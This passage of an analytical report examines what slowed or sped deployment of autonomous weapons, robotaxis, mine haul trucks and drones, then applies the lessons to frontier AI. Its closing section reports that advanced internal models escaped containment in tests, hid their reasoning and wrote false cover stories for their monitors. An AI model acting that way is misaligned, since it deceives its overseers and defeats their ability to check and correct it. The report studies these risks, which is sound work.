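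The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). An engineer who had worked on the weapon told CEPA's author the same. Yet STM had advertised that the drone carried machine-learning software that could respond to vehicles and people. A manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate autonomy when selling a weapon and to play it down after a UN investigation, so neither the advertising nor the denial is strong evidence. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that a witness on the ground could not have told whether the drone was autonomous, because an autonomous drone looks the same as a piloted one.

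The Kargu-2 therefore cannot count as a confirmed case of a weapon choosing human targets by itself. It may have been one.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia entered the war with its own KUB-BLA, in service since 2019, and Lancet-3. It later added a modified version of Iran's Shahed-136. Ukraine received American Switchblades and Phoenix Ghosts, Polish Warmates and Australian Drone40s, but soon depended mostly on weapons it made itself. In 2024 it produced about two million drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. More than 1.5 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. Many carry explosives and are used like small loitering munitions.

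Ukrainian companies then automated the last part of the flight. In a system that the company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot still has to find a truck on the screen, decide to attack it and flip a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it, and the pilot needs to do nothing more.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such AI features in 2024, or about 0.5% of that year's output. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which would be about a million. That was an estimate of what the military wanted, not a count of deliveries. But AI guidance has spread rapidly since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys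 far behind the front.

One of these larger weapons is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months. That is more than 100 a day. Most of the strikes used AI for guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target automatically, so some of these strikes may have been more automated than those using the red square on the pilot's screen. But the figures come from a single unnamed defence source and do not include how often a person approved the target.

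By 2026 automatic final guidance was in routine use, usually over the last several hundred metres (Litnarovych, 2026). Some long-range drones also had it. The Lyutyi, which had hit many Russian oil refineries, still depended on a person for most of its final approach when CSIS interviewed operators of long-range drones. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described drones that navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then switch to automatic control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, 2026). But in September the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, 2026).

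### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

The best available figures come from CSIS.

| Type of mission | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% |
| FPV missions by highly skilled operators | 30–50% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

CSIS describes the improvement as a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, and also as a three- to fourfold increase. These do not quite agree, since the ranges imply a 3.5- to eightfold increase.

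Even the smaller figure would make automatic guidance very good value. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module $100. At a 15% success rate, an army needs an average of 6.7 unguided drones for each hit, which cost about $3,300. At 75%, it needs 1.3 guided drones, which cost $800. This is close to CSIS's estimate that one or two guided drones can replace eight or nine ordinary ones.

The data are weak, though. They come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial that compared similar missions, and the manufacturers had modules to sell. Units may have given the new drones to their better crews or used them in better weather. The 75% may also leave out drones lost before they got close enough to mark a target. Success means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone counted as successful may have damaged a tank without destroying it. Bondar's threefold or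 fourfold figure in Breaking Defense comes from the same research, so it does not independently confirm the result.

A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting system that his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on rough ground. Manufacturers, however, told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour. Both accounts could be accurate if the vehicles the manufacturers described were driving on a smooth road.

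### Reasons to add autonomy

Radio jamming was the main reason for automating the final approach. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that work over about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses that distance in 10 to 15 seconds, but a pilot who loses the signal for that long will usually miss. A drone that has marked its target from further away can finish the attack alone. Automating this stretch therefore solves much of the problem and doesn't require a machine that plans its own mission.

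Automatic guidance also makes up for a lack of skilled pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. Steering by hand is difficult because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 metres in two seconds. CSIS found that Ukraine's larger aim was to remove its soldiers from direct combat, because Russia had many more soldiers.

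The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100. China had banned sales of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine, which encouraged local production. Companies trained small recognition models that could run on cheap chips, and often used free software. Chip supply thus affected the kind of autonomy Ukraine built but did not stop it from building some.

### Reasons to leave it out

More ambitious autonomy needs more computing power and larger batteries. CEPA points out that these reduce a drone's range, speed or payload, or raise its price. Armies can also counter jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, which keeps a person in charge until impact. The pilot in the 110th Brigade expected cables to become more common.

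Errors in target recognition are a harder problem. Both sides use inflatable tanks and other decoys, and bad weather can hide a target. A recognition program may also have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian cars and minivans. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes an imagined case in which two munitions from different makers approach the same vehicle while jamming blocks their communications. With high confidence, one identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly troop carrier. Testing each weapon separately would not show what they would do together.

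Law seems to have mattered less than commanders' preferences. At the time of CSIS's study, Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, but its officials wanted people to keep making the decision to attack. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones flew preset routes by themselves, but that people still controlled some of those sent against especially valuable targets. The comment, which Rozouvan quotes, is slight evidence of the same preference.

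Sources disagree about whether a lack of proof was holding back full autonomy. In early 2023 the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today" (ICRC, 2023). If he was right, the Switchblade was technically ready and lacked only permission. But ICRC (2023) also warns that most information about these weapons comes from sources close to their makers. Two years later, CSIS concluded instead that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because AI was not yet good enough. The CSIS account is more convincing, since Ukraine had strong reasons to use such weapons if they worked. By 2026 the Hornet had weakened that conclusion, at least for attacks on vehicles.

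### How Ukraine tested its weapons

Ukraine kept its formal approval process but sped it up. In the first nine months of 2024 it approved 140 drone designs or configurations for military use, about one every two days. No authority could have collected much statistical evidence about each of them in that time. It could check that a drone flew and carried its explosive safely, then learn the rest from how the drone performed at the front.

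One example of this method is the trial of the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, which combined a range test with combat use. In 2024 its maker, Shield AI, flew it on a range against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front, and it found a Russian air-defence battery, which they attacked with rockets. However, one successful mission is weak evidence of how often the drone would fail.

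The experience of another American company, Skydio, shows why Ukraine valued such evidence. Skydio had designed its older X2 drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. The Defense Science Board had feared that setting requirements years in advance would lead to this kind of failure. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years, and their new model could resist jamming and fly without GPS.

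Evidence from the front also goes out of date. Engineers retrain their recognition software often because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

### What the 2026 war on Iran added

On 28 February 2026 the United States used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, in combat for the first time. Defense News (2026) reports that the drone's designers reverse-engineered it from the Shahed-136. Each costs about $35,000, according to DroneXL (2026). Iran answered with waves of Shaheds (Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*, 2026).

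The American unit that used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, had existed only since December, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026). In March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce the drone (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). The United States could therefore field such a drone quickly once its leaders wanted one, without waiting for a breakthrough in verification.

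It probably did not need such a breakthrough. DroneXL mentions AI flight controls and coordination between drones, but Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family as simple aircraft that follow preset routes. They are effective because an army can afford to launch them in large numbers, while the defender may have to use much more expensive missiles to stop them. Turse (2026) reports in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that by July the United States was running short of interceptors while Iran attacked with both drones and ballistic missiles.

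CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, sees the war as evidence of a new era of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons used in large numbers. The war is good evidence that price and numbers matter, but much weaker evidence for autonomy, because a drone that flies to a place chosen before launch does not select its target.

### Did adversaries gain by skipping certification?

To test Dahm's warning about adversaries, one needs to know who used the weapons first and how autonomous they were.

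| Weapon | Main user | Date | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel and its customers | Developed in the 1980s and 1990s | The weapon, within limits set by a person |
| Harop, Orbiter 1K, SkyStriker | Azerbaijan | 2020 war | A person, according to the makers |
| Kargu-2 | Government forces in Libya | 2020 | Disputed |
| Shahed-type drones | Russia and Iran | From 2022 in Ukraine | A person, before launch |
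| FPV drones with automatic final guidance | Ukraine | Large scale from 2025 | Usually a person |
| Hornet | Ukraine | 2026 | AI did at least part of the targeting in most strikes |
| LUCAS | United States | February 2026 | Probably a person, before launch |

The weapons in the table with the most autonomy came from the United States and its partners, not its adversaries. Israel, an American ally, developed the Harpy and sold it to China and other countries. Ukraine, a democracy with American support, had the clearest record of large-scale automatic targeting by 2026, and an American company made the Hornet. UNIDIR predicted after Libya that the first users of lethal autonomous weapons would be those least worried about poor performance and harm to bystanders, not rich and cautious states. Ukraine's record suggests that urgent need matters at least as much as indifference to harm.

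Dahm was right that forces that require less proof can field weapons sooner. Ukraine approved new designs every few days, and new versions reached the front quickly. So democracies at war also shortened their testing, as the American services had done in Iraq and Afghanistan.

It is harder to show that adversaries gained because they skipped verification. Azerbaijan, Russia and Iran all benefited from their drones, but mostly from weapons whose targets a person had chosen. In Libya, Turkish support also included frigates, artillery, jammers, surveillance and professional military advice, so the panel's judgement that Turkish technology was decisive does not show how much autonomy contributed. These cases better fit the Defense Science Board's 2012 expectation that opponents would gain from cheap drones and a greater tolerance of harm, neither of which requires advanced autonomy.

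A proper test would compare two equally capable forces that demanded different amounts of proof. Russia and Ukraine both adapted their drones during wartime, and no good public record exists of how strictly Russia tests its weapons. China would matter more for Dahm's argument, but these wars provide no evidence about how Chinese autonomous weapons would perform.

### Why fast fielding is not evidence of safety

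Humanitarian organisations object that an army can field a weapon without delay simply because nobody has asked whether it is safe. Stop Killer Robots complained in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that weapons able to target people without meaningful human control were already in use without regulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021, in a statement reprinted by Rešlová, that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to limit where and for how long others may operate.

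The risk of misidentification depends heavily on the type of target. Zachary Kallenborn pointed out to The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, so a Harpy will not mistake the child for its target. A camera-based system might mistake the child for a soldier. The Harpy's long history therefore offers little reassurance about weapons that recognise people. Bode and Watts also worry that each new weapon makes slightly less human control seem normal, without any government openly deciding to accept the change.

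Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with people, who also make terrible mistakes in war. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, set out this argument in 2013 and added that human conduct is "not always a very high standard". If a machine followed the laws of war better than soldiers did, commanders might have a duty to use it. CEPA argues that removing the operator is not necessarily a problem if the machine has the same information as the operator and cannot override the same rules. It also expects armies to use such weapons mainly where military targets are easy to identify.

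If Ukraine does not use an automatic drone, it will usually use another weapon instead. If one guided drone really replaces eight piloted ones, several fewer explosives may land in the wrong place. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country fighting for survival should weigh such ethical questions. The need to survive may justify accepting more risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

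There have already been enough strikes to measure the error rate. By the formula for failure-free tests, 3,000 strikes without a wrong target would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and Ukraine used more than 9,000 Hornets in three months. But someone would have to check what each one hit. The drone destroys its own camera, and when jamming has cut the video link, its operator may not see the last seconds of the flight. Automatic guidance is most useful in those attacks, so an army can use it thousands of times without learning how often it kills the wrong people.

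## Which causes set the pace across the cases

No single cause explains both why armies at war fielded weapons with little evidence of safety and why Waymo held back cars that already crashed less often than human drivers. The table rates how far each possible cause slowed deployment in each case and period. For weapons, deployment means letting the machine choose its own target, because armies already used the weapons themselves in large numbers. The last row covers driverless haul trucks at mines for comparison.

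| Case and period | Capability | Missing proof | Slow approval | Cost | Lack of demand | Public reaction | Likeliest binding constraint (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drones beyond sight, few unequipped aircraft, 2020–2026 | Small | Some | Large | Some | Some | Small | Slow approval (medium) |
| US drones beyond sight, shared airspace, 2012–2026 | Large | Large | Some | Some | Some | Some | Weak sensors and the missing standard together (medium) |
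| Driverless cars, 2010–2020 | Large | Some | Small | Some | Small | Small | Capability (medium) |
| Driverless cars, 2020–2025 | Some | Large | Some | Some | Small | Some | Missing proof (low) |
| Driverless cars, 2026 | Some | Some | Some | Large | Some | Some | Cost and supply of vehicles (low) |
| US military programmes, 2010–2022 | Some | Some | Small | Some | Large | Small | What the services wanted (medium) |
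| US military programmes, 2023–2026 | Large | Some | Small | Large | Small | Small | Capability and production (medium) |
| Loitering munitions, 2010–2021 | Large | Some | Small | Small | Some | Small | Capability (low) |
| Ukraine's drones, 2022–2025 | Large | Small | Small | Some | Small | Small | Capability (high) |
| Mine haul trucks, 2008–2026 | Some | Small | Small | Large | Some | Small | Cost (medium) |

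High confidence means at least a four-in-five chance that the last column is right, and medium means a clearly better than even chance. Low means only that the named cause is more likely than any other. The ratings are judgements made without a formula.

The last column lists proof or approval in three of the ten rows, all civil. In those cases, people who gain nothing from the machine, such as a glider pilot or a pedestrian, bear part of the risk. The Pentagon could relax its own requirements when it wanted a system badly enough, and it often did.

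Confidence is low about what set the pace of driverless car deployment from 2020 to 2025, because outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo was cautious for lack of safety evidence or because its engineers knew about faults.

The definition of a binding constraint doesn't fit drones in shared airspace well, because they needed both a better sensor and a standard for judging it. Supplying only one of these would have changed little.

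Public reaction is not rated large for any case in the table, though it mattered a great deal to Cruise. It worked mostly through the other causes, by giving companies a reason to set themselves a higher standard of proof.

### Driverless trucks at mines

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock out of a pit on private roads that the public never uses, and their owners pay for most of the damage if they fail. Mines should therefore show how fast autonomy spreads when public risk is small and the main questions are whether the machine works and whether it is profitable.

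Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, began a trial of driverless trucks at a Chilean copper mine in 2005 and started commercial service there in January 2008. The mining company Rio Tinto followed in Western Australia late that year, according to Robotics and Automation News (2018). Ten years after commercial service began, Komatsu had more than 100 driverless trucks at work. Caterpillar, its American rival, started with six in 2013 and had more than 150 by November 2018, according to its *Cat® Autonomous Mining Trucks Haul One Billion Tonnes* (2018). The world fleet therefore numbered only a few hundred after the first decade.

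| Date | Autonomous haul trucks worldwide | Largest national fleet |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 476 | Australia, 381 |
| May 2021 | 769 | Australia, 561 |
| 2022 | 1,070 | Australia, 706 |
| May 2023 | Nearly 1,600 | Australia, 975 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | Australia, 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | China, 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | China, 3,843 |

The latest count comes from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). S&P Global (2023) and the trade site Mining Technology published most of GlobalData's earlier counts, and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2022 figure.

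Part of the growth reflects how GlobalData counts trucks. It includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and seems to have missed many Chinese machines. An official of the China National Coal Association, quoted by LINE Today, said China's open-pit coal mines had more than 4,000 autonomous vehicles in 2025, about twice as many as the haul trucks GlobalData counted in all of China that July.

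Outside China, the fleet grew by about 15% in the year to July 2025 but only 6% the following year, to 1,841 trucks. Autonomous and autonomous-ready machines make up an estimated 4.2% of the trucks, drills and loaders in mines worldwide, according to Mining Technology.

Approval does not seem to have caused the slow start. Rio Tinto's trucks had been working for almost seven years when Western Australia issued a code of practice for them. Engineers Australia's *Code of practice for autonomous mining* (2015) reported that the state's mines minister said at the time that mining safety law did not specifically cover autonomous systems.

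Mines still had a general duty to keep workers safe, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum's new code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), linked this duty to a project management plan that needed approval. Under the code, a mine should be able to show that it controls the hazards as far as is reasonably practicable, using evidence such as trials and past incidents. The code also advises mines to keep driverless trucks apart from crewed vehicles where possible, and fencing off a road is much easier than proving that a truck will detect everyone on it.

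The trucks did not have to be faultless either. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. In 18, a crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. But safety seems to have improved overall. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks. That is a before-and-after comparison at one mine, so other changes there may have contributed.

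### Why mining companies adopted or refused them

Suppliers interviewed for *State of the (autonomous) haul* (Rowland, 2024) said mines wanted steadier production and better safety, especially where drivers were scarce. They said the main barriers were cost, complexity, staff training and the difficulty of linking trucks from different makers. The consultancy EY gives a similar list for existing mines, including capital and network equipment, and neither list includes permission from a regulator.

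A mine that adopts driverless haulage has to pay for much more than the trucks. The plan BHP (2022) approved for its South Flank mine covered 41 haul trucks and about 180 other machines, such as excavators, water trucks and site vehicles. Large mines can spread the fixed costs over more trucks, which helps explain why Caterpillar's early customers had fleets of more than 70. By 2024, a Caterpillar manager told Rowland, autonomy could be profitable at mines with fewer than 15 trucks.

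Decisions against automation were often about money too. Anglo American dropped a plan for driverless trucks at its Dawson coal mine after a study reportedly found them uneconomic, and overhauled its 23 existing trucks instead, according to QMEB's *Central Queensland coal mine ditches driverless trucks*. MQWorld reported that BHP went ahead with driverless trucks at several mines but not with driverless trains, which its chief executive said had failed the company's investment test.

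Whitehaven Coal ended its trial of driverless trucks at Maules Creek in early 2024. AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine* quotes the company's managing director as saying that labour had become easier to find, while Mining Monthly pointed to productivity problems. Both explanations are plausible, since a slow driverless truck is still worth having if nobody is available to drive an ordinary one. According to Mining Monthly, the company's driverless trucks later had disappointing output at another mine, Daunia, which makes the productivity explanation more credible.

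Savings on wages alone cannot explain China's boom in driverless mining trucks. China's coal association estimates that 100 driverless trucks save about $5.6 million a year in drivers' pay, according to Tech Edition (2025), or $56,000 per truck. QMEB reported that 500 trucks for BHP might cost up to $800 million, or $1.6 million each. At that price, a truck in China would take nearly 29 years to pay for itself through saved wages, so Chinese mines must be paying far less for their trucks, benefiting in other ways or responding to something besides profit.

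Government pressure is one likely reason. In *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026), the head of CiDi, a Chinese supplier, says that officials set targets for the driverless share of mining by region and year. China had also tightened safety rules to reduce deaths in its coal mines, and mines could respond by taking drivers out of the pit. Demand for safety can therefore speed up the deployment of autonomous systems when the existing work is dangerous.

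Capability and cost are hard to separate completely in mines, because a truck that brakes too often or cannot handle wet roads moves less rock, and its owner will record the problem as poor productivity. Even so, the mines show that a driverless machine can be in commercial use for ten years and remain rare without any serious assurance bottleneck. Komatsu's fleet of very large driverless trucks reached 1,000 only in April 2026, 18 years after its commercial start, according to Komatsu (2026).

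### How long ordinary car features take to spread

Car safety features provide another baseline, because American manufacturers could sell them without waiting for a regulator to approve each one. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that collects insurance data, projected when 95% of registered vehicles would have each feature. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) based these projections on vehicle registrations and data on which models had each feature.

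| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles with it in 2023 | Predicted year of 95% | Years to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80%, counting all cars that offered it | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 2045 | 38 |
| Emergency braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 |
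| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 5% | After 2050 | More than 36 |

New features spread slowly because carmakers first offer them on a few models and people keep their old cars for years. By 2023, front automatic emergency braking was standard on 78% of new models, but only 28% of the vehicles on the road had it. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council. Even though stability control has been compulsory on new light vehicles since September 2011, the institute expects it to take until 2034 to reach 95% of vehicles on the road.

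The predictions are uncertain, partly because the institute had data on optional equipment from only 13 manufacturers. The estimate for stability control has also risen, from an earlier figure of 34 years reported by Automotive Fleet to 39 years in 2024. Cars that last longer may account for some of the increase.

This baseline is enough to explain why driverless cars were still a tiny share of traffic in 2026. But it begins with the first sale, so it cannot explain why a product went on sale late, and a demand for proof is most likely to cause delay before that point. It is also a poor guide to how fast a robotaxi fleet can grow, because a company that owns its cars does not have to wait for millions of households to replace theirs.

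Lane centring steers the car while a person watches the road, so its makers, unlike robotaxi companies, never had to prove that the car could drive alone. Nine years after its introduction, 5% of American vehicles, or millions, had it. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles nine years after it first drove without anyone at the wheel. One would expect this difference if proof were the obstacle to removing the driver, but also if removing the driver were technically much harder and more expensive, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

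### Machines that nobody proposed

A demand for proof may limit deployment mainly by deterring firms from starting projects, before anyone applies for permission. Suppose a delivery drone would cost $50 million to develop and earn $100 million if approved. With an 80% chance of approval, the expected income is $80 million and the project is worth starting. With a 40% chance, the expected income falls to $40 million, so the firm doesn't start. The regulator then receives no application and there are no finished drones in storage, so the low number of drones looks like a lack of interest.

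Of the three checks, looking for waiting machines is useless here. Comparing places can still work, because the firm might build the drone for a more permissive country. But this comparison fails if the firm needs the American market to cover its development costs, because the strict rule would then keep the drone out of every country.

Design choices would give clearer evidence. If a weight limit deters firms, many models should weigh just under it and few just over, and the cluster should shift in countries with a different limit. For American drones, the obvious limit to check is the 55 pounds in the FAA's general rule. Rules can also give designers a reason to keep parts that a machine no longer needs. In May 2026, federal officials were still working on a brake standard to suit driverless cars, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). A company can avoid waiting for such changes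 by leaving the brake pedal in, which makes the car a little worse but hardly delays it.

Abandoned projects would be stronger evidence, especially if company records showed that managers cancelled a working prototype because they didn't expect it to be approved. General Motors' Origin van is the closest example, since it was still waiting for an exemption when the company gave it up, but GM's robotaxi business was by then in serious trouble for other reasons. By contrast, the mining companies' managers openly gave reasons for their cancellations that had nothing to do with certification.

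There is little direct testimony about whether assurance requirements deterred people from pursuing autonomous systems. A drone company told GAO that the FAA's vague guidance made further spending hard to justify, and Paul Scharre thought it was unclear how to begin the 2012 weapons review. Both complaints are more about unclear procedures than strict standards. A clear standard might have deterred fewer people than a vague one, even if it was hard to meet.

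The argument that assurance demands deterred companies from investing is less convincing for driverless cars. General Motors and Waymo put billions of dollars into robotaxis even though the industry knew that safety would be hard to prove. Those demands could still have kept out companies with less money.

If demands for proof deter developers from building some designs, those designs should appear where authorities demand little proof. Mines fit this prediction fairly well, because they used driverless trucks commercially almost a decade before Waymo removed safety drivers from its cars. But a closed site is also technically easier, since the mine can map every road and control who uses it. Ukraine, which approves weapons quickly, is a better test. People still chose most of the targets there until at least 2025, which suggests that weapons that choose their own targets were rare mainly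 because nobody could yet build them well.

Hidden deterrence therefore probably affected American delivery drones, and it may have affected the design of American weapons before 2023. If it was strong, the table understates the effect of approval in the drone rows, because some of what looks like high cost or weak demand would be a reaction to the rules. Researchers could check this a few years after the FAA's final rule takes effect by seeing whether existing services expanded first and new designs followed once firms had time to develop them.

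### Machines that did not work

The opposite objection is that people blame assurance when the machines were never good enough. A developer whose product is late would rather blame a regulator than its own software. Verification researchers have a similar bias.

This objection holds in several cases. Uber's test car had serious faults, some of the drones chosen for Replicator were unreliable, and small drones still lack a lightweight sensor that detects every aircraft. In each case, lowering the standard of proof would have put a weak machine into use or changed nothing.

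Inadequate technology does not explain slow deployment in every case. Waymo's crash record, for example, suggests that its cars were good enough for the streets where they drove.

The two explanations are hard to separate because gathering proof often improves the machine. Suppose a company spends a year validating its driving software, and its engineers find and repair 30 dangerous faults. A car released at the start of that year would have been less safe, though the company may call the whole year validation. If the engineers find no faults and the company releases the version it began with, the year went entirely to gathering proof. Most validation falls between these two cases.

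Release logs could show how much of each delay went into repairs if they recorded which version entered validation, what engineers changed and whether the changes affected safety. Aurora's postponed truck launch would be a good case to study this way. Without such records, the "missing proof" rating for driverless cars after 2020 probably covers some delay caused by unfinished engineering.

### What a few cases can support

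The main cases come from civil drones, driverless cars and weapons. These are a poor sample because they attract attention partly for their well-known delays or dangers. Warehouse robots, farm machines and driverless trains might have far fewer assurance bottlenecks, or different ones. Adding just the mines to the sample made cost look more important.

There are also too few cases to separate the possible causes. If each of the six causes in the table were simply present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and ten rows can cover at most ten of them. Several explanations will therefore fit any pattern that appears. The rows are not independent either. Waymo supplies much of the evidence for three of them, so one unusually cautious company could have shaped the result for the whole industry.

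The causes also affect one another. A drone company, for example, pays observers because it lacks proof that its drones can fly safely without them, so the lack of proof adds to its costs. The ratings separate the causes as well as the evidence allows, but another reader could reasonably attribute some of one cause's effect to another.

The cases support claims about what is possible better than claims about what is typical. Zipline's long wait for an American carrier certificate shows that slow approval can hold back a working service, and the Harpy shows that an autonomous weapon can go on sale without new verification methods. Neither case shows what share of all delay since 2010 came from assurance, and an average across such different machines would mean very little.

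A prediction would be a better test than another explanation of the past. If slow approval limits drones in quiet airspace, flights without observers should multiply there within a year or two of the FAA accepting standards under its final rule. They should grow much less in low airspace full of gliders and crop dusters, where the sensors are still inadequate. Similar growth in both places, or no growth in either, would count against the first two rows of the table.

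## What the record implies for forecasts about frontier AI

People now argue about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, much as Dahm argued about military aircraft in 2010. Some expect a lack of safety evidence to limit deployment. Others think companies and governments will deploy the models without it because each fears being overtaken. Both sides tend to use "deployment" for several different events. A company can finish a model in one year and sell it in the next, and a hospital may not rely on it until long after that.

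### Slow adoption or a race that overrides caution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the modern claim closest to Dahm's in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argued that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work and gave safety as a major reason. They have since put more weight on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years.

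They expect very capable models to stay widely available rather than be withheld by companies, so they think fast release and slow effects can go together. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. State permits caused little of Waymo's delay, so that example is weaker than it looks.

The opposing claim has several versions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Employees with less confidence in their leaders told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn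 in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If they are right, missing evidence is not slowing adoption much, even where a failure could cut off essential services.

The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that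 AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

This forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is not evidence that competition will override safety. Lifland and his colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, which would break that condition. The forecast also doesn't predict release, because a company could reach this milestone without giving any outsider access to the model.

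### Restrictions and delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

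Anthropic imposed this restriction mainly because it had evidence that the model was very good at something dangerous and worried about what other people would do with it, not because proof was missing. Driverless cars hardly raise this problem, since a robotaxi does not become more dangerous to the public by driving better. The restriction lasted only about two months before a run-time safeguard, rather than a new verification method, allowed a similar model to go on general sale.

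More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that, by November, many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

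A model that escapes its restrictions in a test has a fault that better evidence would only confirm, so that part of the problem is not an assurance bottleneck. But Mills' sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, researchers can't show that a model that passes is safe, even when it is.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that pre-training, the first and largest stage, would not begin until at least January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it would give staff time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). Like Aurora's postponed truck launch, this delay probably involves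 both fixing problems and gathering proof of safety.

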